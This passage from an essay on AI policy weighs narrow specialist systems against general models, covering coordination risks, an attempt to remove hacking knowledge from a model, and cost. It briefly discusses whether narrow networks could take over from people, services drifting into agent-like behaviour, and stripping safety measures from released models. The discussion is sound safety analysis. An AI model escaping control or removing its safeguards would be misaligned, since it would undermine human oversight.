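Testing the parts isn't enough, though. If ten specialists work in sequence and each is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only

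0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

of the time, assuming that their errors are independent and none of them corrects another's. Specialists can also affect one another in ways that no test of a single component would reveal. Drexler expects such unintended interactions to be routine.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a prize entry by a self-described outsider, offers a bet that, given equal data and computation, 1,000 narrow networks should beat one large general network at any real business or military objective. That may be right for a task that divides into 1,000 known pieces. But the developers of the leading general models don't limit themselves to equal computation, and customers keep using those models for tasks that nobody foresaw.

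The same essay accepts that narrow AI carries immense risks, but argues that narrow networks couldn't take over from people. Its reason is that their parameters stay fixed after training, so they can't form the memories needed to carry out a plan with several stages. But fixed parameters haven't stopped general models from working on proofs for hours. They write down what they have learned and read it back, as GPT-5.5 did in h1, the system that lets general models use Lean. A specialist that could keep notes might do the same. A better reason to think AlphaFold is safe is that it can only produce protein structures.

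The most ambitious answer is to combine specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest specialist for each important task and, where necessary, joining them into systems whose coordination people have engineered. Such a system could cover much of the range of a general model, but it might no longer be narrow.

### When a combination stops being narrow

A biologist could predict a protein's structure with AlphaFold, use a second program to find molecules that might fit it, and order the most promising ones. Both programs are narrow, and the biologist decides what happens next. If a simple script runs the two programs in the same order every night, the combination is still narrow because nobody can ask it for anything else.

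A language model could replace the script. It would read any request, choose among 100 specialists and decide what to do with their answers. A new task would then need only a new request, as with any general model. A capable language model is general even without tools, so the number of specialists matters much less than what coordinates them. A person could use 1,000 narrow programs without creating a general system.

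For the same reason, a general model doesn't become narrower by using specialist tools. When GPT-6 Astra relies on a dedicated model to measure depth in a photograph, it gets a better measurement and keeps all its other abilities. Safety concerns about those abilities remain, and the specialist may add to them.

Aguirre would accept some combinations that are general as a whole, provided no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor and understand how the components work together. This could be a sensible safety rule, but it is looser than a commitment to build only specialist systems. It would also be hard to write into law. Drexler admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that a group of connected services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

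A developer could compromise by using a small, weak language model as the coordinator and leaving the difficult work to specialists. Aguirre counts small language models among the least worrying systems. But a weak coordinator may use good specialists badly. Even the general models that Han and colleagues tested sometimes made new mistakes when given tools, because they combined the findings badly. Customers would want a better coordinator, and a developer could most easily provide one by using a more capable general model.

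Anyone writing a narrow-AI policy would also have to decide whether a specialist counts as narrow if a general model helped to make it. AlphaProof learned from problems that Gemini had translated, and Nvidia's small programming model got most of its improvement by imitating DeepSeek's general model. Stockfish also trained on another system's evaluations, but that system, Leela, only plays chess. If the policy allowed help from general models, somebody would still have to build them, but a ban would rule out the way some of the best specialists were trained.

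MIRI's draft treaty falls between these positions. Existing general models would remain available, so developers could presumably still use them to prepare training data. But those models would hardly improve, and specialist systems that depended on them might stop improving too.

### Whether a general model can be made narrow

Developers could also start with a general model and take out the dangerous parts. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor.

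The removal had a real effect, since it doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

- **Transfer from programming.** To break into a program, an attacker looks for a mistake in it. A model that has learned to find and fix mistakes has already learned much of this skill.
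- **An incomplete filter.** Attack methods also appear in ordinary technical material. A correction to a program, for example, often shows where the security hole was. Removing all such material would damage the model's ability to write safe code.
- **Reasoning during the test.** A model that can run commands can try an attack, read the error message and try something else. It may work out a method that it never saw in training.
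- **The test itself.** The tasks may reward persistence and general programming skill more than specialised knowledge of attacks, so the score may say little about how dangerous the model is.

If the filter missed a lot, a stricter one should lower the score much further. If the hacking ability comes mainly from programming skill, a stricter filter would do little, and Moonshot would have to make the model worse at programming to make it worse at hacking. Moonshot could learn more by training small models with filters of different strictness and testing them on security holes discovered after their training data was collected.

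Removing knowledge from a general model may work better when few other subjects require it. Most general models do poorly on biological sequences, which suggests that gaps in training can leave a general model very weak at something. Hacking knowledge is probably hard to remove because it overlaps so much with programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

Even a successful removal may not last. Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so others can train it further on whatever they like. Aguirre warns that once a powerful model is freely available to modify, people can probably strip out its safety measures. He would therefore restrict what developers may release.

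Limiting what a system can produce is an easier way to make it narrow. Drexler suggests several ways to constrain an AI system, including training it only on selected material and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Stockfish's small network learned from Leela in much this way, and it can only output a score for a chess position, so it couldn't write a fraudulent email whatever its training data. But this works only if a fixed kind of output is enough. A system that answers tax questions has to write sentences, and it is much harder to guarantee that a system able to write any sentence will stick to tax.

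### Performance, cost and range of tasks

A developer of narrow AI could probably keep its performance at or near the top in chess, protein structure, weather forecasting and tasks that need exact measurements. It would have more trouble in mathematics, where general models have overtaken most specialists, and in other work that begins with a request in ordinary language. Programming is hard to place because Nvidia's specialised system outscored every human contestant on the 2026 olympiad problems, but a developer who refused to use general models couldn't have built it the way Nvidia did.

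Whether a narrow or a general system costs less depends on how often people need the task done. GraphCast can produce a weather forecast far more cheaply than a language model could write out the numbers. For rarer and more varied tasks, general models can be cheaper. On PutnamBench, GPT-5.5 with Lean cost about a quarter as much per problem as the specialist Aleph Prover.

Specialist systems are often much cheaper to develop than general ones. David Wu trained KataGo, a very strong Go program, on fewer than 30 graphics cards. MIRI puts the 2025 price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has, at roughly $500,000. By contrast, it cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 general models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, ten times the limit in its treaty. A small organisation can therefore enter the market for specialists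 much more easily, but it may have to compete with a general model whose developer has already paid for the training and can offer it for one more use at almost no extra cost.

A narrow-AI developer would lose most on the range of tasks its systems could do. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Both companies mainly sell access to general models, so customers value what those models offer. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey also used AI every day.

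Revenue doesn't measure profit or show whether customers would have bought good specialist systems if somebody had offered them. It also misses much of the value of specialist AI, because AlphaFold's predictions and Stockfish are free, and income from systems that choose which video to show next is counted as advertising. The scientists' average of seven hours saved doesn't show how much of the saving came from general models. Nobody seems to have measured what the same customers would do with a full set of specialist systems and no general model.

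How much a company would give up by taking a narrow path therefore depends on its business. A company that sells weather forecasts might give up very little, but one that wanted OpenAI's customers would have to build new specialist systems about as fast as those customers thought of new tasks. No developer has come close to doing that without help from general models.

A country that took this path alone would keep its chess engines and forecasts, but its offices, software companies and laboratories would have less help from AI than their foreign rivals. If those rivals accepted the same limits under a treaty, the country's competitive position would depend less on how good its specialist systems were and more on whether inspectors could find anyone secretly training a larger system.
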